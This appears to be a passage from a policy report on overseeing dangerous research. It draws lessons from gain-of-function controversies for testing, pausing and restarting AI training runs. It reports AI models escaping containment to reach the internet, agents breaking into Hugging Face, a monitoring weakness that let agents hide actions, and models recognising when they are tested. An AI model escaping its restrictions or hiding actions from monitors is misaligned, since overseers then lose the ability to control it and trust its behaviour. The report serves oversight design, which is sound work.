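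NIH had not required either team to stop if it succeeded. The main dispute began in autumn 2011, after the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. In December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the work.

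This plan was hard to carry out because no system existed for giving the missing details to the health officials and scientists who needed them. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to the American journal.

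In January 2012, leading flu researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they eventually extended to a year. At the end of March, as the board was meeting, the government issued the first of the dual-use policies covered in the previous section. By then the scientists had made the viruses, analysed the results and written the papers. Overseers could still influence who read the findings and what research came next, but they could no longer decide whether the experiments should happen. Since the result was the stated goal of the research, overseers could have had the same argument before funding it.

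### Boston University and the choice of comparison

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid coronavirus that combined the original strain of the COVID-19 virus with the spike protein of Omicron, the variant then spreading around the world. The team wanted to know whether the spike, the part of the virus that attaches to cells, explained why Omicron caused milder disease.

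The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice in one experiment, compared with 100% for the original strain and none for Omicron. The university compared the hybrid with the original strain and said the research had made the virus less dangerous, while critics compared it with Omicron and said the research had made a mild virus deadly. The mice were unusually vulnerable to the virus, so none of these percentages estimates the danger to people.

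Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, so a rule has to specify which one counts. A scientist studying the spike protein would naturally use the original strain as the baseline, while a public-health official would more sensibly ask whether the hybrid would be worse than the viruses already circulating if it escaped. AI overseers face the same choice. A company could compare a fine-tuned model with its own earlier version, with the best model available to the public, or with whatever model its reviewers had in mind at admission, and get a different answer each time.

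The university and its funder also disagreed about whether the team should have notified the government. The university's biosafety committee and Boston's public health agency had approved the work. NIAID funded some of the team's research, but NIAID official Emily Erbelding said that the team's grant applications had not mentioned this experiment and that the agency would have wanted to discuss it in advance. The university replied that it had no duty to tell NIAID because it had paid for the experiments itself and the federal grants had only helped develop the tools and techniques. NIH began looking into the experiment only after the paper was public.

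A laboratory can use federal money for its equipment and private money for a particular experiment, so a rule tied to funding needs to specify which money triggers it. The auditors in the EcoHealth case cite a January 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The office found that unclear policy and other gaps might allow proposed research on altered pathogens to go ahead without appropriate oversight.

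### Halting a whole category

The government has twice stopped many projects at once instead of waiting for problems in individual ones. It first did so with a pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories that summer. While officials reassessed the risks and benefits, they also asked scientists with other funding to pause voluntarily.

The government tried to limit the damage from the pause by exempting most testing of naturally occurring viruses. Agency heads could also make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. Scientists wanted mice that could catch MERS so they could test vaccines and treatments, and the pause initially stopped some attempts to develop them. MERS was then causing outbreaks in the Middle East, so a long delay could itself have been dangerous.

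The pause had affected 21 projects by the time it ended in December 2017, according to Francis Collins, then NIH's director. NIH had made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Officials granted an exception when they thought stopping a project would do more harm than continuing it, which did not mean the project was safe. The other 11 projects faced a delay of up to 38 months, almost two-thirds of a typical five-year grant.

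The pause also did not stop EcoHealth's experiments with SARS-like and MERS-like viruses, which worried many people. NIAID accepted that nobody could reasonably expect the viruses to become more dangerous. Even with a broad halt, somebody has to decide which projects it covers, and they can wrongly include a project or wrongly leave one out.

The second halt was the round of suspensions that followed the May 2025 presidential order. NIH's instructions took effect immediately, as the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) explains, and adopted the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. That definition resembles the one in the 2026 policy.

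The main dispute was about which projects met that definition. Critics objected to the suspension of the tuberculosis studies and antibody research, but there is a case for including some of the tuberculosis work. The disease kills more than a million people a year, and drug-resistant strains are much harder to treat. Resistance to treatment is also one of the order's seven outcomes. But scientists have to study resistance to overcome it, and many such experiments carry little risk of causing an outbreak, so treating them all alike would restrict a lot of harmless work. Officials could have separated the riskier experiments from the rest by asking how each one might cause widespread harm.

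By November 2026 the suspensions had lasted about 16 months, more than a quarter of a five-year grant. A laboratory can lose trained staff in that time, and some experiments have to start over, so the real delay may be longer than the suspension.

An important advantage of broad halts is that they don't depend on a scientist noticing a problem and reporting it. They also give officials time to write better rules. The pause of 2014 led to the 2017 framework, and the suspensions of 2025 preceded the 2026 policy. But a government can write rules without stopping all the research they will cover. A halt is easier to defend if it has an end date and a quick way to exempt low-risk projects.

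### What went wrong in more than one case

In all four individual cases, outsiders learned what had happened because the scientists reported it. NIAID found out about EcoHealth's hybrids from progress reports, and the other results became widely known through papers or talks. No inspector discovered any of them. Self-reporting worked to that extent, but it followed the schedules of grants and journals, which move much more slowly than an experiment does.

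The delays had different causes. No rule required the mousepox team to report quickly. With bird flu, the government knew what the teams were trying to do but had not planned for their success. Boston University didn't think it had to tell NIAID. Of the four, only EcoHealth had agreed to a specific duty to stop and report, so only its case shows how such a duty works in practice. NIH was also slow to act on its own rules in that case, whereas the biosecurity board advised on the bird flu papers within a few months.

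Disputes over the benchmark were central to the EcoHealth and Boston University cases but not to the other two. Everyone agreed that the mousepox virus had overcome vaccination and that the flu viruses had spread between ferrets. In both cases, the viruses had gained a new ability. "More growth" is a matter of degree, so it needs a baseline and a method of measurement. An overseer can avoid some arguments by using new abilities as triggers where possible. For an AI model, "completes a working attack without help" would be easier to apply than "is much better at hacking", although it may give less warning.

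One case is too few to estimate how often stop-and-report clauses fail, and this one is unrepresentative because it became famous through its connection to Wuhan. A scientist who reached a benchmark, stopped work and telephoned NIH would probably never appear in the news or in an Inspector General's report. NIH could provide much better evidence by counting the grants that have had such clauses and the scientists who have reported a result under them, and by measuring how long the agency took to respond.

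## Testing for dangerous capabilities while an AI project is under way

Life-science overseers have mostly had to wait for scientists to report surprising results, but AI overseers can look for them by testing checkpoints while training continues. If the invented company from the first section tested every three days, it would get three sets of results from a nine-day run, whereas EcoHealth owed its funder one report a year.

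### From checkpoint to alarm

Testers first choose a checkpoint. One from the middle of the main training run can continue a text but hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, so it may fail at a task even though it has the necessary knowledge. Testers therefore usually need a copy that has had some post-training. They also need one that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task. Even then, an early checkpoint is a poor substitute for the finished model, as Epoch AI's comparison of two versions of Mythos Preview showed.

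Next the testers try to draw the ability out, which researchers call elicitation. This is easy to do badly. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it probably hadn't badly underestimated its models. But the omission was significant, because Davidson and colleagues found that written reasoning alone can improve a model a great deal.

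Ideally, testers would try as hard to elicit dangerous capabilities as the most capable person they are worried about. They can't do that for every checkpoint if they need results within a day. The usual compromise is to run a quick automated test on each checkpoint and investigate further if the score looks worrying. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes this approach, pairing automated tests with "deep dives", which can include trials with human experts.

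The testers should decide what score counts as a trigger before they see any results, because a team with a deadline can usually explain away a bad result. OpenAI sets "indicator" scores in advance. A model that reaches one may have crossed a capability threshold, and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group then looks at the evidence.

The model's behaviour during training can also be a trigger. In August 2026 OpenAI described detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is much faster than the 24 hours in the American life-science policy.

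The people who hear about a trigger mostly work for the developer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. At least 200 employees get the full report, so many people could object if the public version were misleading. But none of them has the power to stop a project, which the draft treaty would give its inspectors.

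Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who are meant to have access much like an employee's. That access should at least let them learn of a bad result before the public does.

### When a test is due

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, even during a training run. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In 2024, one round finished three days late. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, arguing that testing every three months led to rushed, lower-quality tests. From October 2024 until February 2026, a model needed a full assessment if its effective compute was four times that of the last fully tested model, or if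 six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

The two halves of that rule are fairly consistent. If methods improve 16-fold a year, as in Scher's median estimate, six months of progress adds another factor of four, but at threefold a year it adds a factor of only 1.7.

Within a single run, though, a fourfold rule can leave a long gap. The invented company's nine-day run reaches a quarter of its final compute after two and a quarter days. If the company tested then, the rule would not require another test until training ended almost a week later. Other developers chose different multiples, and nobody had a strong argument for any particular number. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework used a twofold increase. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

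Anthropic has since dropped its multiple. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It mostly sets deadlines for publishing and has no fixed schedule for testing. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it determines between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This requirement covers risks from automated research and from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The 30 days run from the determination, so a slow investigation doesn't breach the rule. These duties don't cover a checkpoint that nobody is using yet.

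OpenAI ties its assessments mainly to deployment. Version 2 of its framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company described the framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), and in August it said it would revise it. The framework covers new frontier models, powerful agents used only inside the company, and significant changes to an existing model's conditions of use, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, so OpenAI has to test for that level before it has a finished product.

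Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. The company runs early-warning tests designed to alert it before a model reaches these levels, and says that it also applies precautions before then (Google DeepMind, 2025). The new version adds "tracked" capability levels in some domains. A critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these additions but finds that the new section on governance is thin and that the whole framework still depends on the company's own judgement.

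The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Developers of models with systemic risk agree to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They choose these points themselves but must describe and justify them in a framework they send to the EU's AI Office. The Code suggests defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, computation per answer, or the tools and permissions a model has. This list comes closest to covering all the routes by which an approved project can become more dangerous, including the two that leave the weights unchanged.

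| Framework | When the developer must assess or report | What raises the alarm | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Report every 3–6 months; within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk in an internal model | A judgement that a model has crossed a described threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2, with the August 2026 monitoring rules | Before covered deployments; continuous monitoring of some training | Indicator scores; suspicious activity | Safety Advisory Group; for urgent alerts, the teams on call |
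| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Early-warning tests, and before major external releases | Alert thresholds below the critical level | Internal reviewers |
| EU Code of Practice | At trigger points the developer chooses; full assessment before release | Results that call for a deeper assessment | Developer, which reports to the AI Office |

The overseer of a small supervised project could use the Code's list and choose its own numbers. For the invented company, the overseer might require tests every three days, before anyone connects the model to a new tool, and after any fine-tuning, however brief.

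### How large a safety buffer should be

The safety buffer, the gap between the warning level and the dangerous level, has to be at least as large as the growth in capability that could happen before the next test result arrives.

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. With tests at every fourfold increase, this would have left a factor of 1.5 for mistakes. But the company couldn't show that it had the buffer. In its 2024 review, it admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this, because existing methods could not predict abilities confidently enough. The company had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered this a minimal risk while abilities were improving smoothly, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

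A buffer measured in test scores is easier to use. Let *D* be the score at which a model counts as dangerous, *g* the fastest daily rise that the overseer considers plausible, *i* the number of days between checkpoints and *r* the number of days it takes to get a result. Let *e* be the improvement that somebody might get from tools or prompts the testers didn't try, and *m* the error in the measurement. The warning level is then

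*W = D − [g × (i + r) + e + m]*

The numbers in this example are invented. The testers have 40 practice attacks of five steps each, and they score the 200 steps separately, giving the model a correct starting point for each one. The reviewers decide that a score of 80% is dangerous, because a model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete about a third of the attacks (0.8^5 ≈ 33%). In the company's earlier runs, scores never rose by more than 5 points a day. The team tests a checkpoint every three days, and each test takes a day.

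| | Checkpoint every 3 days, results in 1 day | Checkpoint every day, results in half a day |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the next result | 4 × 5 = 20 points | 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 points |
| Untried tools and prompts | 10 points | 10 points |
| Measurement error | 6 points | 6 points |
| Buffer | 36 points | 23.5 points |
| Warning level | 44% | 56.5% |

Suppose the model scores 31% on day 3 and 48% on day 6. On the slower schedule, the second score is a trigger, although at that rate the model would complete only about 2.5% of the attacks. Testers who counted only complete attacks might have seen none. On the faster schedule, 48% would not be a trigger, and the run could continue. Frequent testing therefore allows a smaller buffer and interrupts fewer harmless projects, but it means paying for three times as many tests.

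The weak point is *g*, because the fastest rise in past runs puts no limit on the next one. Du and colleagues saw some skills improve abruptly during training, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its own safety case. Changing the buffer as evidence comes in partly addresses this. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of the previous version of the framework, Google DeepMind tightens its alert thresholds if progress speeds up. In the example, the score rose by 17 points in three days, or nearly 6 a day. That already exceeds the assumed maximum, so the overseer should widen the buffer whether or not the score is a trigger.

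### Raising a tier without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it had not used before. These included stronger security for the model's weights and filters on conversations that might help somebody make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said that it had clearly ruled out dangerous help from every earlier model but could no longer do so with this one, although it had not established that the model could give such help.

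The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force at the time, made this a natural decision because it allowed a model to keep the ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. A model in the uncertain zone could not meet that condition. Anthropic therefore had to show that the model was safe, and running out of conclusive tests was enough to change the model's tier.

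OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI defined High capability in biology and chemistry as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the system as High and switched on the matching safeguards. A year later, the company applied the same reasoning at a higher level when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity.

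A developer can also take on the duties of a higher tier while judging that a model belongs in the lower one. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

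These decisions make sense when the burden of the extra safeguards is much smaller than the harm they might prevent. But repeating them indefinitely makes the tiers less useful. By July 2026 OpenAI was treating even its cheapest new model as High in two domains. If 45 of 50 projects are in the same tier, the tier does little to help an overseer decide which ones to inspect this week. At some point the overseer needs either a new tier above the old one or better tests to sort the projects within it.

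### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic raised its own risk status based on a forecast. The relevant threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, the company crosses it if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automated research is substantially responsible.

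Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, and progress compounds. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the rate, one year's gain would be 9^2, or 81-fold.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under double and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, the independent evaluator, calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In the policy's own example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold, which leaves little safety margin below the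 threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. METR's earlier review of the February report (METR, 2026) was more critical. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

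On the same day, METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

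The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

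Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

Five days later, Anthropic (November 2026) said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes this as activating part of the safety policy.

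METR's estimate does not prove that Anthropic had also crossed the threshold based on observed progress. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models. METR compared current progress with a single period, and if Anthropic was unusually slow during part of it, the later speed-up would look larger than it was. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

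The word "expect" provides a safety buffer because it lets the company act before the doubling is certain. It also meant that nobody had to settle whether an estimate of 1.97 fell short of two. But an expectation is harder to audit than a test score. Anthropic could presumably have formed the same expectation in August, when its central estimate was already so close to two, and an outsider could not have told from the policy's wording that the company was late. An overseer who wants to use forecasts as triggers should ask for them in writing at every review, with a number and a date, to compare with what happens.

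### False alarms and misses

Frequent testing is likely to produce false alarms even if each test is fairly reliable. Suppose a team tests ten checkpoints for four dangerous skills, and each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. If the team repeated each test that raised an alarm, using fresh problems, and acted only when the second result agreed, this would fall to about 10%. But if a test catches a truly dangerous checkpoint 80% of the time, requiring two alarms lowers that to 64%. An overseer might reasonably restrict the project after the first alarm and wait for the second before doing anything expensive.

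Misses are harder to count, because most go unnoticed unless something goes wrong. A small test can miss a rare success. If a model fails at all of 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

Ruling out success by a patient attacker this way is very expensive. To be 95% confident that 1,000 attempts would have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, testers would need nearly 60,000 failures in a row. Carlini and colleagues paid roughly $20 a run to search an operating system. At that price, testing one skill at one checkpoint would cost more than $1 million. This cost is another reason to score the steps of an attack separately.

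Once the best models get nearly everything on a test right, the test can no longer show whether the next model is slightly better or far better. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this had happened to the company's best task-based tests of automated research, which left the company less sure that the risk was low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from late November, likewise find that research abilities are becoming harder to measure. Models also often recognise that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

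Testers sometimes have the wrong models to test. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public releases could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Scores from unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. An overseer who waits for a finished product can misjudge a project's progress in the same way.

Safeguards also need testing, because a project may be in the right tier without getting the protection that tier requires. According to the same commentary on the August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological filters that it had overlooked for eleven months. That is longer than the longest interval between its Risk Reports, so Anthropic could have published at least one scheduled report without anyone noticing the gap.

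## Pausing an AI project, reviewing it again and deciding its future

When a test result suggests a danger, someone has to stop the work, tell the overseer, find out what the result means and decide whether the project can continue. One credible result should be enough to justify a day's pause, because a pause that short disrupts the work little and is easy to reverse, but ending a project permanently requires much stronger evidence.

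In the hypothetical case from the first section, a week into a nine-day training run, a tester saw the company's model break into an unfamiliar program without human help. The table shows one possible response. Its time limits are suggestions, except for the 24-hour limit, which comes from the American life-science policy.

| Step | Who decides | How fast | Evidence | Who bears the burden of proof |
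|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Whoever sees the result | Minutes | One credible result | Nobody yet; a reasonable worry is enough |
| Notice | Project lead, or the tester directly | 24 hours | Raw logs and a list of every copy of the weights | Company, to show that its report is complete |
| Re-review | Reviewers from outside the team | Two weeks | Repeat tests on fresh problems | Overseer, to confirm that the result is real |
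| Decision | Overseer | Two days after the re-review | The reviewers' written findings | Company, to show that it can continue safely |
| Restart | Overseer, after an outside check | When the company meets the conditions | Failed attempts to defeat the new safeguards | Company |

The overseer has to confirm the result because otherwise one botched test could end a good project. The burden of proof then moves to the company, which knows the model best and gains most from continuing.

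### The first hours

The tester should be able to stop the run without asking permission. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, keeping 64 chips idle for a day costs about $4,600. If a stolen or misused copy of the model could do $10 million of damage, a day's pause is worth the money as long as it has at least a 0.05% chance of preventing that damage. For the largest runs, with 100,000 chips, a day's pause costs about $7 million, so developers will be tempted to wait for more evidence before pausing, although their models could also do much more harm.

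On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training got past the restrictions meant to keep it off the public internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. That is five times as long as OpenAI's own monitoring rule allows. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the kill switch failed. A hold needs a manual backup, such as a named person who can disconnect the machines, and the team should practise using it.

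OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models, as Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The wider pause made sense because the gap was in the company's network restrictions, so other runs might have had the same problem. The invented company doesn't yet know what caused its result. It should pause this run and any other that uses the same data. It should also block use of the saved checkpoints, because the latest one can already write attacks.

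A hold that covers evaluation also stops the tests that would show how serious the problem is. OpenAI had a good reason to accept this, because it no longer trusted the environment where it ran its models. The invented company's test environment hasn't failed, so its testers should keep working on an isolated machine.

### Telling the overseer

The company's report should include the test result, the raw logs, and a list of every copy of the weights and who can use each one. The overseer should take its own copy of the logs on the first day, because EcoHealth's funder asked for laboratory notebooks years later and never got them. Sometimes outsiders also need to know. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

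Heavy penalties for reporting a result could persuade a company to hide it, so the best answer is to punish concealment and keep the cost of honest reporting low. If a two-week hold costs the company $65,000 in idle chips and it has a 10% chance of being caught hiding something, a fine of more than $650,000 would make reporting less expensive than hiding. The company can reduce its loss further by saving a checkpoint and giving up the rented chips until the overseer decides. But if every report ended a project, the fine would have to be far larger, and people would look harder for reasons not to report.

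It also helps if the overseer has other ways to find out. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would protect and reward whistleblowers, and the treaty's technical staff would run the reporting channels. A tester whose manager wants to finish the run could then go straight to the overseer.

### The second review

The team wants to finish its project, and the people who admitted it may want to defend their earlier judgement, so at least some reviewers should be new to the project. The reviewers need to establish whether the result is real and what caused it, then decide whether they would admit the project today, knowing what it can do.

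Suppose the new model breaks into six of 20 fresh programs, and the best model that anyone can download, given the same programs and tools, breaks into one. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in the new model's favour would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. The comparison matters because restricting a model achieves little if the public already has an equally dangerous one.

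The federal body that reviews American life-science proposals normally has 90 days, which would be ten times as long as the company's entire training run. The compute needed for a given ability would also roughly halve in that time if it falls 16-fold a year, which is Scher's median estimate. A two-week review is long enough for several rounds of testing, and the overseer can extend it if the company is slow to provide information.

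In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and its guidelines are an early version.

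A safety case is useful partly because it states the developer's assumptions. In its safety case for the September run, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, OpenAI could see that the case no longer held, whether or not the model had done any harm.

A developer that writes its own safety case is still judging itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects a comparison by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, between outside monitors such as METR and bank regulators. He argues that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

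Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection by proposing a law under which government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power but expects disputed judgement calls, because nobody yet knows how to assess these risks well. He still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. The overseer of a supervised project can already refuse to let the work continue, which is the main power Karpf finds missing.

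### Choosing what happens to the project

| Decision | Conditions that favour it | What would justify it for the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | The alarm was false, or the ability adds nothing to what the public already has | The model fails the fresh tests, or the downloadable model does as well |
| Continue under stronger safeguards | The risk is real but comes from one thing the overseer can control | The model succeeds only when it has a particular tool |
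| Narrow the project | The risk comes from a part of the work that the team can drop | One batch of training data caused the jump, and an earlier checkpoint lacks the skill |
| Move to a stricter tier | The project is still worthwhile, but it needs closer supervision throughout | The skill is general, and the company can protect the weights |
| End it | The risk outweighs the benefit even with the best safeguards available, or the overseer can't trust the team | The company can't protect the weights, or it hid earlier results |

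The re-review results rule out continuing the project unchanged. A single safeguard would not be enough either, because the model succeeded on six different programs and the reviewers don't know of one tool or permission that explains its success.

Narrowing the project probably won't remove a skill the model has already learned. For example, a company that wants a model to answer customers' questions might offer to remove all computer code from the last two days of training, but the model would probably still be able to attack software afterwards. The company would do better to go back to a checkpoint that fails the tests for that skill, if it has one, and train from there on different data. If the day-three checkpoint is the last harmless one, the company loses four days of work. Retraining could also fail, because Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that a model can learn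 to attack software simply by becoming a better programmer.

If no earlier checkpoint will do, the overseer has to choose between moving the project to a stricter tier and ending it. The seven days already spent on training are not a reason to continue. The last two days would increase the model's training compute by only 29%, so the company should explain why it needs them. It may have a good reason. For example, its model may still make too many mistakes to be useful.

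A stricter tier is then the most reasonable choice if the company can meet its conditions. Unlike a single added safeguard, it would change all of the project's supervision, including how often testers examine the model and which later changes need approval. But a company with 64 chips may not be able to afford the security of a large laboratory, and moving the project to a stricter tier would then end it in practice. The overseer could avoid this by letting the company finish the work in a facility that already has the necessary protection. If no such facility will accept the project, the overseer should end it.

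### Conditions for restarting

When the overseer decides to pause a project, they should write down the conditions for restarting it. Otherwise people may settle for whatever safeguards the company has installed by the time it gets impatient.

In September, OpenAI set two conditions for resuming training. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. It announced the restart on 23 October.

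The red-teaming was necessary because earlier security upgrades had failed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training. OpenAI then upgraded its security, but the upgrades proved insufficient, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Fixing the known fault isn't enough if a capable model can look for others.

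When OpenAI announced the restart, outsiders had not confirmed all of its repairs. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI said it had since patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. An overseer should require outside verification of repairs before allowing a project to restart.

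The invented company's conditions might include a test of each day's checkpoint and secure storage for the weights, which the overseer's own testers have tried and failed to break into. They should also include a new trigger, such as another hold if the model breaks into at least 10 of 20 fresh programs. If the model's true success rate is still 30%, a test will set off this trigger by chance about 5% of the time. If the rate has risen to 50%, a single test will miss the change about 41% of the time, so the overseer should use more than 20 programs if it can.

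### What the draft treaty's pause order leaves open

The draft treaty lets its technical staff order a pause if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The order can cover one training run or a whole class of runs, and lasts until the staff consider it safe to proceed. This puts the burden of proof in roughly the right places, because the staff need a worrying result to stop the work and somebody then has to persuade them that it can resume.

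A class order is useful when several projects share the cause of a problem. If the invented company's model had learned its skill from a public dataset, the staff could pause every monitored run that used the same data. If they didn't know the cause, they might pause all runs above a certain size and let them resume one at a time as test results came in. The broad life-science pauses suggest that such an order needs a quick way to exempt harmless work.

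Scher and colleagues don't define "worrisome" in the articles on definitions and training. A vague term lets the staff respond to dangers nobody predicted. But American and Chinese officials could easily disagree about whether breaking into six programs out of 20 is worrisome, and a company can't prepare for a standard it doesn't know. The treaty could list some results that always lead to a pause, such as completing an attack without human help, and leave the staff free to act on others.

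The order also has no time limit. The staff don't have to reach a decision by any date or explain what would change their minds, so a pause could become a permanent ban without anybody deciding to end the project. But if the order expired automatically, a harmful run could resume just because the staff were busy. A better rule would keep the pause in place but require a written decision within, say, 30 days, with reasons and conditions for restarting.

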